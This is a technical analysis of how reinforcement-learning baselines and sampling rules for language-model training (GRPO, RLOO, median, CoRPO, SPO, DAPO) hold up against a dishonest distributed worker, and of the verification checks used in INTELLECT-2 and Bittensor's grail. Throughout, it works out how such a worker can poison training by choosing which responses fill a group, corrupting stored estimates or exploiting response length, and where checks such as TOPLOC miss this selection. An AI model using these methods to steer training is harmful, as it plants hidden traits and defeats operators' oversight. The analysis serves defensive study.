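*The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) gives this proof for a baseline made from other samples. Han and Hu (2026) point out in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* that such a baseline may use the rest of the group only because the sampler draws every response independently. According to *Le Critique* (2026), a paper on learned value models, independence is sufficient but not strictly necessary, since the product only has to average to zero.

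A dishonest worker can break the proof in two ways. If it selects the response itself, the second factor is no longer zero. If it selects the other responses in the group after seeing that response, the average no longer splits into two factors.

For example, suppose a worker fills the first place in each group with an unselected response from the model. If that response is correct and opens with the remark about the weather, the worker adds seven wrong responses, and the first response gets an advantage of +0.875. If it is correct but lacks the remark, the worker adds seven correct responses, and it gets 0. These first responses are a fair sample of the model's output, but training on their advantages still teaches the model to talk about the weather.

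The condition also gives honest workers some protection under partial-group control. If the dishonest worker submits its responses before seeing theirs, its rewards can't depend on what they wrote. It can still reverse the sign of one honest response's advantage, as in the test. But it shifts the baseline by the same amount whatever the honest workers write, so its effect on the honest responses' updates averages out over many groups, leaving only noise. The dishonest worker then steers the model only through the text of its own responses. This protection disappears if workers can read each other's responses before submitting. It also doesn't fully hold with GRPO's divisor, which depends on the reward of the response whose advantage it scales.

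Han and Hu identify another way the proof can fail. Trainers usually clip or otherwise limit the probability ratios that correct for responses generated with older parameters. With limited ratios, the weighted gradient direction no longer averages to zero, so even a constant baseline can change the average update. Their remedy for token-level ratios, score centering, subtracts that direction's expected value. Score centering corrects for the limits on the ratios and assumes the responses are fair samples from the worker's model.

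### Counting a response in its own mean

GRPO's mean includes the response under discussion, so the baseline is not independent of it. The effect is easy to work out. Let mᵢ be the mean reward of the other G − 1 responses. The group's mean is rᵢ/G + (1 − 1/G)mᵢ, and subtracting it from rᵢ gives

rᵢ − mean = (1 − 1/G)(rᵢ − mᵢ).

Including a response in its own group mean multiplies its advantage by 1 − 1/G, which is 0.875 for a group of eight and 0.5 for a group of two. Hu and colleagues derive the same factor for the average advantage when the other responses in the group are sampled honestly. The factor is the same for every response, so a higher learning rate cancels it. It matters only if group sizes vary, because smaller groups then get less weight.

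REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) uses mᵢ as the baseline. By the identity above, its advantage is the mean-centered advantage times G/(G − 1), as *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025) also shows. Han and Hu conclude that RLOO and Dr. GRPO are practically equivalent. If the trainer then divides by the standard deviation of the RLOO advantages, the constant factor cancels, and *Thompson Sampling via Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) proves that the result is exactly GRPO's advantage. *What Broke & Why* accordingly tells practitioners to expect only a modest improvement from RLOO.

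RLOO removes a statistical bias but doesn't reduce the worker's leverage. It multiplies the mean-subtracted reward by a positive constant, which can't change its sign. In the test, the response still gets +0.1 in the first group and −0.043 in the second. The proof that RLOO is unbiased assumes that the other responses in the group are independent, which isn't true when a dishonest worker chooses them.

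### A median in place of the mean

A few extreme rewards can move a mean far but barely affect a median. In the test, the median of the eight rewards is 0.5 before and after the worker's change, so a median baseline gives the response an advantage of +0.1 both times.

*MC-GRPO* (Kim, 2026) proposes a median baseline for honest training with small groups, where the mean is noisy. To measure the noise, Kim sampled 128 responses to each of 250 prompts, treated the sign of each response's advantage over all 128 as correct, and checked how often smaller random groups gave the opposite sign. The signs disagreed most often in groups of two and four, and less often with a median than with a mean. (The usual median of two numbers equals their mean, so the improvement Kim reports for groups of two must depend on some other convention.) In a separate experiment, Kim reversed a random share of the advantages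 during training. Reversing 5% lowered accuracy by about four points.

MC-GRPO generates G + 1 responses, with G even, so that one of them is the median. That response has an advantage of zero, so the trainer drops it and updates on the other G. The method also replaces the standard deviation with the median absolute deviation (MAD), the median of the rewards' distances from their own median:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − median) / (MAD + ε)

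To check whether the extra response alone explained the gains, Kim also trained with ordinary GRPO advantages computed over G + 1 responses and dropped the response with the smallest advantage. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K for a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

| Responses used in each update | GRPO | GRPO with an extra response | MC-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.92 | 79.68 | 83.54 |
| 4 | 81.34 | 80.36 | 84.01 |
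| 8 | 84.53 | 83.25 | 84.60 |

The middle row is the best evidence for the method. The top row is less certain because the paper is inconsistent about whether MC-GRPO generated three or four responses there. Across five model and dataset combinations, MC-GRPO gained between 2.2 and 2.7 points with four responses and between 0.02 and 2.6 with eight. With four responses, training the small Qwen3 model took 7% longer. These tests all used mathematics problems with checkable answers, and Kim cautions that the gains may not carry over to learned reward models.

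The median stops protecting a response once about half the group has higher rewards. In the test, raising the rewards of three of the seven companions to 1.0 lowers the response's advantage from +0.1 to +0.05, and raising a fourth makes it −0.2. In MC-GRPO's group of nine, four companions at 1.0 bring the advantage to zero and five make it −0.4. A worker that controls the whole group can always include enough high-reward companions to do this.

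When a worker controls only part of a group, how far it can move the median baseline depends on the honest rewards. If it supplies three of nine responses, it can place the median anywhere between the second-lowest and second-highest of the six honest rewards. This hardly matters if the honest rewards are close together. But if three of them are 0.2 and three are 0.9, the worker can choose either value as the baseline.

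Rewards of 0 and 1 are an extreme case of such a split. In an odd-sized group, the more common value is the median, so every response with that value gets an advantage of zero. The MAD is also zero, because more than half of the distances from the median are zero. If six of nine responses are correct, the printed formula gives each correct response 0 and each wrong one −1/ε, which is minus one million when ε is one millionth. Kim's accuracy reward for the MATH problems takes only the values 2 and 0, so presumably either the training code included a step missing from the formula or the optimizer shrank the huge gradients.

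Without the MAD, the advantages have reasonable values, but the worker can still influence them strongly. With four correct and five wrong responses, each correct one gets +1 and each wrong one gets 0. If one wrong response becomes correct, the five correct ones get 0 and the four wrong ones get −1. So when eight honest responses are evenly split, the ninth alone determines whether training reinforces the correct responses or penalizes the wrong ones.

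### A floor under the baseline

Garg and colleagues proposed Correctness-Relative Policy Optimization (CoRPO) to keep training from reinforcing wrong responses that scored above a weak group's mean. Its baseline is the group's mean or a fixed correctness threshold, whichever is higher:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − max(threshold, mean)

In their answer-judging task, they set the threshold at 0, between the rewards for right and wrong verdicts. The wrong verdict that scored −1 in a group with a mean of −1.125 then gets an advantage of −1 instead of +0.125. A response that scores below the threshold can't get a positive advantage, whatever other responses are in its group.

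Models trained with CoRPO were less accurate than those trained with GRPO on the kind of problem used in training, but more accurate on the other kind. After training on coding problems, average accuracy with CoRPO was 65.5% on coding and 61.7% on mathematics, compared with 67.1% and 60.2% with GRPO. After training on mathematics, it was 61.5% on mathematics and 47.2% on coding, compared with 63.0% and 47.0%. The validation sets contained 196 coding and 157 mathematics problems, so a difference of 1.5 points amounts to only two or three problems.

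When a group's mean is above the threshold, CoRPO uses it as the baseline, so a worker can still suppress an acceptable response by surrounding it with better ones. Both means in the test are above a threshold of 0.5, so the advantages are +0.0875 and −0.0375, the same as without CoRPO. In Garg and colleagues' training, the mean was the baseline for about 30% of responses early on and about 80% by the end. As the model improves, the worker's choice of the other responses therefore sets the baseline more often.

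CoRPO also strengthens some attacks that use failing responses. Take rewards of 0 and 1, a threshold of 0.5, and a group with one correct response and seven wrong ones. The correct response gets +0.5 instead of the +0.875 it would get from subtracting the group mean, which limits inflation. But each wrong response gets −0.5 instead of −0.125, so a worker can submit seven failures in a particular style and discourage that style four times as strongly.

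### A stored estimate for each prompt

A trainer can take the baseline from outside the group. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (SPO; Xu and Ding, 2025) keeps a running estimate of the model's success rate on each prompt. Each time a prompt comes up, the model writes one response, and the trainer subtracts the previous estimate from its reward, so the baseline can't depend on that reward.

The estimate comes from two counts, α for past successes and β for past failures. Before adding each new reward r, the trainer multiplies both by a forgetting factor ρ, which is less than 1:

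α ← ρα + r,  β ← ρβ + (1 − r),  estimate = α / (α + β)

The factor shrinks the more the model has changed since it last answered the prompt, down to a set minimum, so old results count for less. Finally, SPO standardizes the advantages over the whole batch.

In the test, the response scores 0.6 and the stored estimate is 0.5, so its advantage is +0.1 whatever the other responses in the group score. A worker can change this only by corrupting the estimate beforehand, and the forgetting factor ρ determines how fast it can do so. Once the counts have settled, they total 1/(1 − ρ), and each new reward moves the estimate a fraction 1 − ρ of the way toward that reward. If ρ is 0.875, for example, two earlier responses that score 1.0 raise the estimate from 0.5 to 0.617, which changes the advantage to −0.017. If ρ is 0.96, it takes six such responses to make the advantage negative.

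Those responses have to arrive on separate occasions, so the attack is slower than filling one group and leaves a record. Honest workers that answer the same prompt in between also lower the estimate again. If their responses always score 0.5, the attacking worker must supply more than a fifth of the responses to that prompt to keep the estimate above 0.6 on average.

The first few responses to a new prompt matter far more than later ones. Xu and Ding sample several responses per prompt before training to set the initial estimate. *Skip-Connected Policy Optimization for Implicit Advantage* (2026) uses the same kind of tracker but starts from a default value that the first reward replaces entirely. A worker that responds first to a prompt can therefore submit a failure, which sets the estimate to the lowest value and gives the next correct response the largest possible advantage.

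Corrupting the estimate can also change which prompts the model trains on. SPO samples each prompt with a weight of √(v(1 − v)) + 0.05, where v is the prompt's estimate, to favour prompts of medium difficulty. Lowering v from 0.99 to 0.5 makes a prompt 3.7 times as likely to come up. A worker could use this to bring back easy prompts that suit its purpose, even though the trainer chooses the prompts.

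With a stored estimate, a worker also doesn't need to include failures. If the estimate is 0.2, the first correct response gets +0.8 regardless of how the other responses in the group score, so the worker can submit only correct responses with its chosen trait. Each one raises the estimate, which limits the damage. With ρ at 0.875, the advantages of an unbroken run of correct responses to that prompt total at most 0.8/(1 − 0.875) = 6.4. A failure from any worker lowers the estimate, so later correct responses can earn more advantage.

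SPO appears to improve honest training. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that could run Python code averaged 3.4 points higher on five mathematics benchmarks when trained with SPO than with GRPO. SPO also doesn't have to wait for the slowest response in a group, which made training 4.35 times as fast in a simulation of tasks with very uneven durations. The stored baseline may not be the only cause of the accuracy gain, since SPO also changes the normalization and the choice of prompts.

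### A fixed threshold

The trainer can also subtract a fixed threshold from every reward. A worker can't change this threshold by choosing which responses fill the group. With a threshold of 0.5, the test gives an advantage of +0.1 both times.

A fixed threshold makes honest training noisier. In their paper on *SocialRL*, a method for training models to hold conversations, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) show that a baseline adds noise roughly in proportion to its squared distance from the true expected reward. If a model solves a prompt 90% of the time, the variance of its 0/1 reward is 0.09. A threshold of 0.5 adds 0.4², or 0.16, so the update has about 2.8 times as much variance as with an accurate baseline, assuming that gradients are about the same size for correct and wrong responses. Garg and colleagues reject a purely fixed threshold because it gives every acceptable response a positive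 advantage, which leaves little pressure to improve from good responses to the best ones.

A worker can also exploit a fixed threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, every correct response gets an advantage of +0.5, however often the model already succeeds. Unlike the stored estimate, the threshold doesn't rise when a worker submits only correct responses with its chosen trait.

### A learned value model

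The baseline can also come from a value model, as in PPO. The trainer fits this network to past rewards, usually by minimizing the squared error. To corrupt it, a worker has to supply misleading responses over many training steps. The network generalizes, so failures on one prompt may lower its predictions for similar prompts, while honest responses to similar prompts raise them again. How quickly a worker could shift the predictions depends on the network and its learning rate. A search of the literature up to October 2026 found no experiment that measured this.

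A value model also creates a risk that a single baseline per prompt doesn't. If a worker submits correct responses with the remark about the weather and wrong ones without it, the value model can learn to predict a higher reward as soon as the remark appears. PPO commonly gives tokens credit for raising the prediction, so the tokens in the remark would get more credit than the arithmetic around them, whereas GRPO gives them all the same credit. Honest responses that contain the remark and fail would correct the prediction, but there would be few of them if the policy rarely makes the remark.

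The guarantee of an unbiased update is also limited. In *SocialRL*, Wang and colleagues prove it only for an exact value model and for advantages that use the full reward instead of later predictions. They state that the proof doesn't cover an approximate value model, clipping, or the usual blend of rewards and predictions.

A value model takes extra memory and compute but doesn't guarantee better results. In Hu and colleagues' experiment with Python tools, PPO averaged 21.85%, slightly below GRPO's 22.58%.

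### The baselines under whole-group and partial-group control

The next table applies each baseline to the test and then to a worker that spreads a trait. In the last four columns, rewards are 0 or 1, and honest workers solve the hard prompt 20% of the time and the easy one 80% of the time. None of their responses has the trait. Each number in these columns is the sum of the advantages of the responses with the trait, divided by the total number of responses in the group. The advantages are rewards minus the baseline, with no divisor. Under whole-group control, the worker chooses the mix of correct responses with the trait and wrong responses without it that most strongly promotes the trait. Under partial-group control, it supplies a quarter of the responses, all correct and with the trait, and the numbers are averaged over the possible responses from honest workers. The median is the usual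 one for a group of eight, and both thresholds are 0.5.

| Baseline | Test: before and after | Whole group, hard prompt | Whole group, easy prompt | A quarter, hard prompt | A quarter, easy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group mean | +0.0875, −0.0375 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| RLOO | +0.1, −0.043 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| Median | +0.1, +0.1 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.002 |
| CoRPO | +0.0875, −0.0375 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
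| Stored estimate, still accurate | +0.1, +0.1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Fixed threshold | +0.1, +0.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Accurate value model | +0.1, +0.1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

When a worker controls every response to a hard prompt, all four baselines that pass the test allow a stronger push than the group mean does. They ignore some or all of the other responses in the group, so the worker needs fewer failures, or none, to give its correct responses a high advantage. A trainer that assigns all the responses for a hard prompt to one worker would therefore make this attack easier by switching to one of these baselines.

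The figures for the stored estimate apply to a worker's first submissions. When the worker controls only part of the group, its successes gradually raise the estimate, and the push on the hard prompt falls from 0.20 to 0.15, the same as with the group's mean. On an easy prompt, a worker that supplies every response can first submit failures to lower the estimate. With ρ at 0.875, eight failures lower it from 0.8 to 0.27, so the next correct response gets an advantage of +0.73 instead of +0.2.

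The figure of 0.002 for the median on easy prompts applies only to reinforcing a trait. Most responses to easy prompts are correct, so the median reward is nearly always 1, which gives correct responses an advantage of 0 and wrong ones −1. If the worker fills its quarter of the group with wrong responses that share a trait, it pushes against that trait with a strength of 0.19, compared with 0.15 when the group mean is subtracted.

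## Discarding uniform groups and averaging over tokens

The baseline and the divisor determine each response's advantage. The weight of that advantage in the update depends on whether the trainer replaces uniform groups with mixed ones and whether it averages over responses or over tokens.

### Replacing uniform groups

Uniform groups leave the model unchanged, and all-correct ones become more common as it improves. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes dynamic sampling to address this. The trainer collects a group of responses to each prompt, scores them, and drops every group in which all or none are correct. It repeats this with new prompts until the batch is full, then computes advantages and updates the model.

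They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics questions, with 512 prompts per batch and 16 responses per prompt. They added five changes to GRPO one after another, and the table shows accuracy on the 2024 AIME exam after each addition.

| Training method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 30% |
| + ignoring responses cut off at the length limit | 36% |
| + more room for probabilities to rise before clipping | 38% |
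| + a gradual penalty for very long responses | 41% |
| + averaging over tokens | 42% |
| + dynamic sampling | 50% |

Dynamic sampling brought the largest gain, but the size of its contribution is uncertain because Yu and colleagues report only this order of adding the techniques and no repeated runs. The extra generation hardly lengthened training, because waiting for the longest responses usually takes up most of a generation step anyway and the model needed fewer steps.

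Xiong and colleagues object that the filter mostly discards very hard and very easy prompts, which tilts training towards prompts of medium difficulty. GRPO already has this tilt, because uniform groups have zero advantages there too. The filter doesn't strengthen it if the trainer draws replacements from the same pool of prompts, since every prompt's expected contribution then grows by the same factor. Xiong and colleagues' own method reduces the tilt by drawing more responses to the same prompt.

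A run labelled DAPO may not include the filter. *Beyond Sparse Rewards* (2026), a paper on models that interpret micro-dramas, uses DAPO's average over tokens but leaves out dynamic sampling.

### The mean of the groups that remain

Over all honest groups, the group's mean reward is an unbiased estimate of the model's success rate. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* proves that this stops being true when only mixed groups count. For a success rate p and groups of size G, the expected mean of the mixed groups is

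(p − p^G) / (1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G).

The denominator is the probability that a group is mixed, and the numerator leaves out the all-correct groups. If G is 8 and p is 0.1, the numerator is almost exactly 0.1. A group is all wrong with probability 0.9⁸, or 0.430, so the denominator is 0.570 and the expected mean of a mixed group is 0.176. Every mixed group contains at least one correct response, so its mean is at least 0.125, which is above the success rate of 0.1. At a success rate of 0.9, the expected mean is too low by the same amount, and at 0.5 it equals the success rate.

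With a true success rate of 0.1, a correct response should get an advantage of +0.9 and a wrong one −0.1, without dividing by the standard deviation. In mixed groups, the averages are +0.79 and −0.17. Discarding uniform groups causes almost none of the shortfall for correct responses to hard prompts, which the paper emphasizes, because at this success rate a group that contains a correct response is almost never uniform. The shortfall comes from counting the response in its own mean, which RLOO avoids. Discarding uniform groups mainly affects the wrong responses, whose average advantage would otherwise be −0.09.

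These errors also do not change the average direction of a prompt's update. The discarded groups would have contributed nothing, so the average update from mixed groups is the average from all groups divided by the share of groups that are mixed. At a success rate of 0.1, the average from mixed groups is about 1.76 times the average from all groups.

The paper's check on real prompts is weak evidence that the bias matters in practice. The check used 50 MATH prompts on which a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had given exactly one correct response out of eight, and measured the success rate on each over 128 responses. The rate was below one in eight on 24 of these prompts, and on 15 of 50 prompts from a second dataset. For most of the prompts, the mean of the group of eight had not been too high. This doesn't contradict the proof, which starts from prompts with a known success rate rather than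 groups with a known result.

### Reweighting by the model's history

The paper's correction is called History-Aware Adaptive Difficulty Weighting (HA-DW). It keeps a running estimate C of the model's accuracy on whole batches. After a batch with accuracy b,

C ← (1 − σ)C + σb,

where σ is the standard deviation of C over recent batches. C therefore moves faster while the model is changing and slows down as it settles.

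The trainer compares each group's mean with C's value before the batch. Let M be the distance between them. If the group's mean is below C, the trainer treats the prompt as hard and multiplies positive advantages by λe^M and negative ones by λe^(−M), where λ is a constant. If the mean is above C, it swaps the two factors. Rare successes on hard prompts and rare failures on easy ones therefore get more weight.

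HA-DW raised GRPO's average score on five mathematics benchmarks from 46.5 to 48.7 for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, from 49.6 to 52.5 for an 8-billion-parameter one, and from 25.7 to 27.1 for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Doubling the group size to 16 without reweighting raised the smaller Qwen3 model's score only to 47.0. HA-DW's gains persisted across five training runs.

It is less clear that the history produces these gains. With C fixed at 0.5, the smaller Qwen3 model still reached 47.8. With λ at 1.0 instead of 1.3, it reached only 47.4, so more than half of the improvement depended on a constant that enlarges all advantages equally.

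The stored history does little to constrain a dishonest worker. C describes the model's accuracy on whole batches, so it doesn't record how the model usually does on a particular prompt. The trainer estimates a prompt's difficulty from the group's own mean, and a worker that controls the whole group chooses that mean.

Suppose C is 0.8 and the model solves a prompt 90% of the time. An honest group with seven correct responses out of eight would count as easy. If the worker submits an evenly split group instead, the prompt counts as hard and M is 0.3. Leaving out λ, each correct response gets +1.35 and each wrong one gets −0.74. The push on a trait that all the correct responses and none of the wrong ones have rises from 0.50 to 0.67. With two correct responses and six wrong ones, the push is 0.75, so the worker gets a stronger push from fewer responses with the trait. If only one response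 is correct, it gets +5.20, about twice GRPO's maximum for a group of eight.

The worker could also try to move C, but this is slow. If σ is 0.02 and the worker's failures lower a batch's accuracy by 0.2, C falls by 0.004. Judging difficulty from a separate record for each prompt, like the one in SPO, would be safer, because the prompt in this example would count as easy no matter how the worker filled the group.

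The paper did test random errors by reversing the rewards on some hard prompts. This lowered the average to 43.5 for GRPO and 44.1 for HA-DW, reducing HA-DW's lead from 2.2 points to 0.6. The test didn't cover dishonest selection.

### A worker's share of the surviving groups

When most prompts are easy, most honest groups are uniform and drop out, while a dishonest worker can make sure that its own groups stay in. At a success rate of 95%, the probability that an honest group of eight is mixed is

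1 − 0.95⁸ − 0.05⁸ ≈ 0.34.

Suppose a worker supplies 25% of the groups and mixes correct and wrong responses in all of them. The honest groups that survive amount to 75% × 0.34, or about 25% of everything submitted. The worker then holds about half of the retained batch. The same calculation gives these shares for other success rates:

| Honest success rate | Honest groups that survive | Worker's share if it supplies 10% | Worker's share if it supplies 25% |
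|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 10% | 25% |
| 80% | 83% | 12% | 29% |
| 90% | 57% | 16% | 37% |
| 95% | 34% | 25% | 50% |
| 99% | 8% | 59% | 81% |

This derivation assumes that the worker controls whole groups, that the model has the same success rate on every prompt, and that the trainer requests replacements from all workers in the original proportions. If prompts vary in difficulty, the average survival rate over the prompts replaces 0.34. More honest groups survive when groups are larger. With 16 responses per group, as in *DAPO*, 56% of honest groups survive at a success rate of 95%, and the worker's share falls from 50% to 37%.

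The worker has this advantage even without the filter. In an unfiltered GRPO batch of 32 groups, the worker supplies eight mixed groups, and about eight of the 24 honest groups are mixed. The other 16 have zero advantages, so the worker already supplies half of the groups that change the model. Dynamic sampling replaces those 16 with mixed groups in the same proportions, which doubles the number of mixed groups from both the worker and everyone else.

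The worker's influence can exceed its share of groups. At a success rate of 95%, most surviving honest groups have seven correct responses and one wrong one. If the worker's groups are evenly split between correct and wrong responses, they account for 59% of the combined pushes with GRPO's divisor and 67% without it.

The 50% figure also depends on how the worker gets its failures. If it uses genuine failures, it needs about 21 samples to assemble a group with one failure, and 80 for a group split evenly between successes and failures. Honest workers draw eight samples per group, or about 24 per retained group. If the worker has a quarter of the computing power instead of a quarter of the submissions, it gets about 27% of the retained groups when each of its groups has one genuine failure, and 9% when they are evenly split. Telling the model to fail avoids most of the extra sampling.

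A trainer could instead reserve a fixed share of the retained batch for each worker and replace each discarded group with another from the same worker. The dishonest worker would then hold 25% of the mixed groups, down from 50% under ordinary GRPO, so dynamic sampling can reduce its influence. Honest workers would have to generate about three times as many responses to fill their shares.

A worker with partial-group control can influence which prompts stay in the batch, even though the trainer selects them. Suppose the worker supplies two of the eight responses in every group and the honest success rate is again 95%. If it submits one correct response and one wrong one, the group always stays. If it submits two correct ones, the group stays only when at least one of the six honest responses is wrong, which happens 26% of the time. The worker can thus make a prompt almost four times as likely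 to stay in the batch.

### Three ways to average over tokens

A response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so the basic policy-gradient formula adds up the tokens' contributions without dividing by length. GRPO instead divides each response's sum by its number of tokens and then averages over the responses.

Suppose two wrong responses each have an advantage of −0.58, and one has 100 tokens while the other has 1,000. Dividing by length gives each token in the longer response a tenth of the penalty that each token in the shorter one gets. Among correct responses, it gives more weight to each token in a short one. Liu and colleagues argue that this encourages a model to write short correct responses and long wrong ones. They suggest that it accounts for some of the growth in response length that other researchers had taken as a sign of better reasoning.

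They found the same division in five open-source implementations of PPO, although PPO's formula doesn't contain it. They guess that it came from pretraining code, where every sequence has the same length and the division does no harm.

Yu and colleagues noticed that very long responses often contain gibberish or repetition, which GRPO penalizes only lightly per token. DAPO therefore sums the contributions of all tokens in a group and divides by their total number. Dr. GRPO, which also drops the standard deviation, divides by a constant such as the maximum response length. The table compares the three rules, leaving out the advantages, for a group with one response of 1,000 tokens and seven of 100 tokens each.

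| | GRPO | DAPO | Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of a token in the long response, relative to one in a short response | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| Long response's share of the group's weight | 12.5% | 59% | 59% |
| Weight of this group, relative to a group of eight 100-token responses | 1 | 1 | 2.1 |

DAPO and Dr. GRPO distribute weight the same way within a group but differently between groups. DAPO gives a group of long responses the same total weight as a group of short ones, while Dr. GRPO gives the long group more. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) describes DAPO's divisor as global. If a trainer implements this as the number of tokens in the whole batch rather than in each group, the relative weights are the same as in Dr. GRPO.

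The corrections seem to affect response length and stability more than accuracy. Averaging over tokens added only one point of accuracy in Yu and colleagues' experiment, but they report steadier training and healthier growth in response length. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025), which compares training on correct and on wrong responses, found the same performance trends with Liu and colleagues' correction as with standard GRPO.

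### Which lengths help a worker

The response lengths that are most useful to a worker depend on the averaging rule and on whether the trait is a short phrase or a style used throughout the response.

| Rule | To promote a short phrase | To promote a style throughout |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Short correct responses | Length makes no difference |
| DAPO, averaging within the group | A group with few tokens in total | Long correct responses, short wrong ones |
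| Dr. GRPO | Length makes no difference | Long correct responses |

Under GRPO, the remark about the weather gets ten times as much weight in a correct response of 100 tokens as in one of 1,000. Penalties scale the same way, so a worker can discourage a phrase more strongly by putting it in a short incorrect response. It could also make the model's incorrect responses longer by submitting mostly short ones, whose tokens get the heaviest penalties.

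DAPO's rule allows a much stronger push on a style than GRPO's does. Suppose a group has one correct response of 1,000 tokens, written in the worker's chosen style, and seven wrong responses of 100 tokens in an ordinary style. The correct response has an advantage of +2.65 and supplies 59% of the tokens, so the push toward its style is 1.56. Under GRPO the push is 0.33, and the most any group of eight can reach is 0.50. With four long correct responses and four short wrong ones, DAPO's rule gives 0.91. The worker therefore gets a stronger push from one long correct response than from an even split, and needs only one response in its chosen style. One long wrong response with seven short correct ones gives a push of 1.56 against the wrong response's style.

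Under Dr. GRPO, an even split remains the best choice, but the worker can increase its group's weight in the batch with long responses. Suppose each of 31 honest groups contains eight responses of 500 tokens. If the worker's group has four correct responses of 4,000 tokens and four wrong ones of 100, it supplies 11.7% of the batch's tokens but only 3.1% of its responses. Within-group averaging prevents this by giving every group the same total weight.

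Both corrections should also help Blagoev and colleagues' attack, which lengthens responses. GRPO gives less weight to each token in a long correct response, and the corrections remove that reduction. This is a prediction from the formulas, because the experiments on these corrections didn't include an attacker.

DAPO's penalty for very long responses limits such an attack only near the maximum length. In Yu and colleagues' settings, the penalty is zero up to 16,384 tokens and grows steadily to −1 at 20,480. If responses are normally a few thousand tokens long, an attacker could still make them several times longer without penalty.

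Like a bonus for formatting, the penalty gives the reward more than two possible values, so a worker can reverse the sign of a correct response's advantage by choosing the rest of its group. DAPO's basic reward is 1 for a correct response and −1 for a wrong one, and the penalty lowers the reward for a correct response of 18,432 tokens to 0.5. That reward is 0.19 below the group's mean if the other responses are six shorter correct ones and one wrong one, so training suppresses the response. It is 1.06 above the mean if the others are one shorter correct response and six wrong ones, and training then reinforces it.

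## Checks on how a group was filled

A trainer can try to verify three things about a group of responses from an outside worker:

- **Provenance:** the right model, given the right prompt, produced each response.
- **Fair sampling:** the worker picked each token at random, using the model's own probabilities.
- **Completeness:** the group contains every response the worker generated for that prompt.

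Only a completeness check rules out selection, because responses that a worker has picked from a larger set can still pass provenance and sampling checks. Open training networks mostly use those two checks.

### What INTELLECT-2 checked

INTELLECT-2 checked provenance with *TOPLOC*, a method that Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) designed for companies that sell access to language models. A model's last layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for each token it processes. Every 32 tokens, the worker takes the 128 largest activations and compresses them into a 258-byte proof. A validator then runs the finished response through its own copy of the model and compares the activations. The worker has to generate tokens one at a time, but the validator can process them all at once, so Jaghouar and colleagues say checking is up to 100 times as fast as generating. Producing the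 proofs slowed their workers by about 1%.

Different processors round numbers differently, so the comparison has to tolerate some mismatches. Ong and colleagues allowed the exponent, which gives a number's rough size, to differ in up to 38 of the 128 values. When nothing was altered, different hardware and software produced at most 28 mismatches. Adding an instruction to praise tacos, the hardest prompt change to detect in their tests, produced at least 67. They found no false positives or false negatives, but they warn that subtler changes to a prompt would be harder to catch.

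A worker that secretly tells the model to fail, or to write in a certain style, therefore risks detection. However, Ong and colleagues acknowledge that the proof doesn't cover how the worker chose the tokens. It shows that the right model processed the text, but not that the model wrote it. INTELLECT-2 used other checks alongside the proof.

| Check | What passing it establishes |
|---|---|
| TOPLOC proof | The right model processed this prompt and response |
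| Token sampling | The chosen tokens' probabilities look like those of text the model wrote itself |
| Termination | The response reached the length limit, or ended with an end token that had a probability above 0.1 |
| Prompt seed | The worker answered the prompts assigned to it |
| Value bounds | The reported rewards and advantages lie within a set range |
| File format | The trainer can load the file |

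Several of these checks target workers that do less work than they claim, by using a smaller model or stopping early, whereas selecting responses takes more work. Jaghouar and colleagues mention cherry-picking, by which they mean choosing easy prompts. To prevent this, they compute a seed from the worker's address, the training step and the number of files the worker has submitted in that step. The seed determines which prompts the worker must answer, but doesn't limit how many times it can try each one.

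The termination rule can also reject honest work. If the model gives the end token a probability of 0.05 at some point, fair sampling still picks it there one time in twenty. INTELLECT-2 penalized and removed any worker whose file failed a check, so a false alarm could get an honest worker removed from the run.

### Bounds, and who computed the advantages

The bounds on advantages can't identify a lopsided group. INTELLECT-2 used groups of sixteen, where no normalized advantage can exceed 3.87, however the responses were chosen. An honest group with one success reaches that value when all its failures have the same reward, so the bounds must allow it. The bounds would flag a worker that reported an advantage of 50, but not one that selected its group and reported the correct advantages.

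The bounds on rewards had to be loose too. INTELLECT-2 specified a target length in each prompt and subtracted 0.0003 from the reward for every token above or below it. A wrong response of 32,000 tokens to a prompt with a 2,000-token target would legitimately score −9. The penalty also meant that correct responses could receive different rewards, so a worker could reverse the sign of a correct response's advantage, as with DAPO's penalty for long responses.

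The trainer probably used the advantages that workers reported. Jaghouar and colleagues describe recomputing token probabilities on the training cluster, because the workers' software gave numerically unstable ones, but they don't mention recomputing rewards or advantages. Prime Intellect, the company that ran INTELLECT-2, says the workers computed the rewards. In *Peeking Under the Hood of prime-rl*, kevinbdsouza (2025), an outside programmer who read the training code with an AI model's help, says the trainer loads precomputed advantages from the workers' files. These notes are weak evidence, since they also misdescribe TOPLOC as a way to control response length.

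Recomputing rewards and advantages prevents workers from misreporting them, but not from choosing which responses fill a group. Prime Intellect's newer software no longer computes advantages on the machines that generate responses. According to the current documentation for *prime rl*, a central program called the orchestrator requests the responses and computes the advantages. The company may also have stopped using outside workers for its main training runs. *INTELLECT-3* (2025), the report on a later model, describes the orchestrator and the processors used, but has no section on verifying untrusted workers.

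### Checks on Bittensor

Bittensor is a network that pays participants in cryptocurrency for work on separate projects, called subnets. One subnet, grail, distributes response generation much as INTELLECT-2 did. Templar Research's *grail-v0* describes a 1.5-billion-parameter model that improved from 12.7% to 47.6% on the MATH benchmark after training on responses from anonymous workers.

Grail's validators recompute the rewards and confirm that each worker answered its assigned prompts. They also compare activations at 16 positions in a response, using four bytes per position. Templar Research estimates that a worker who guesses has about a one in 2¹⁴⁸ chance of passing this test. A worker who fails the test loses access for about two hours.

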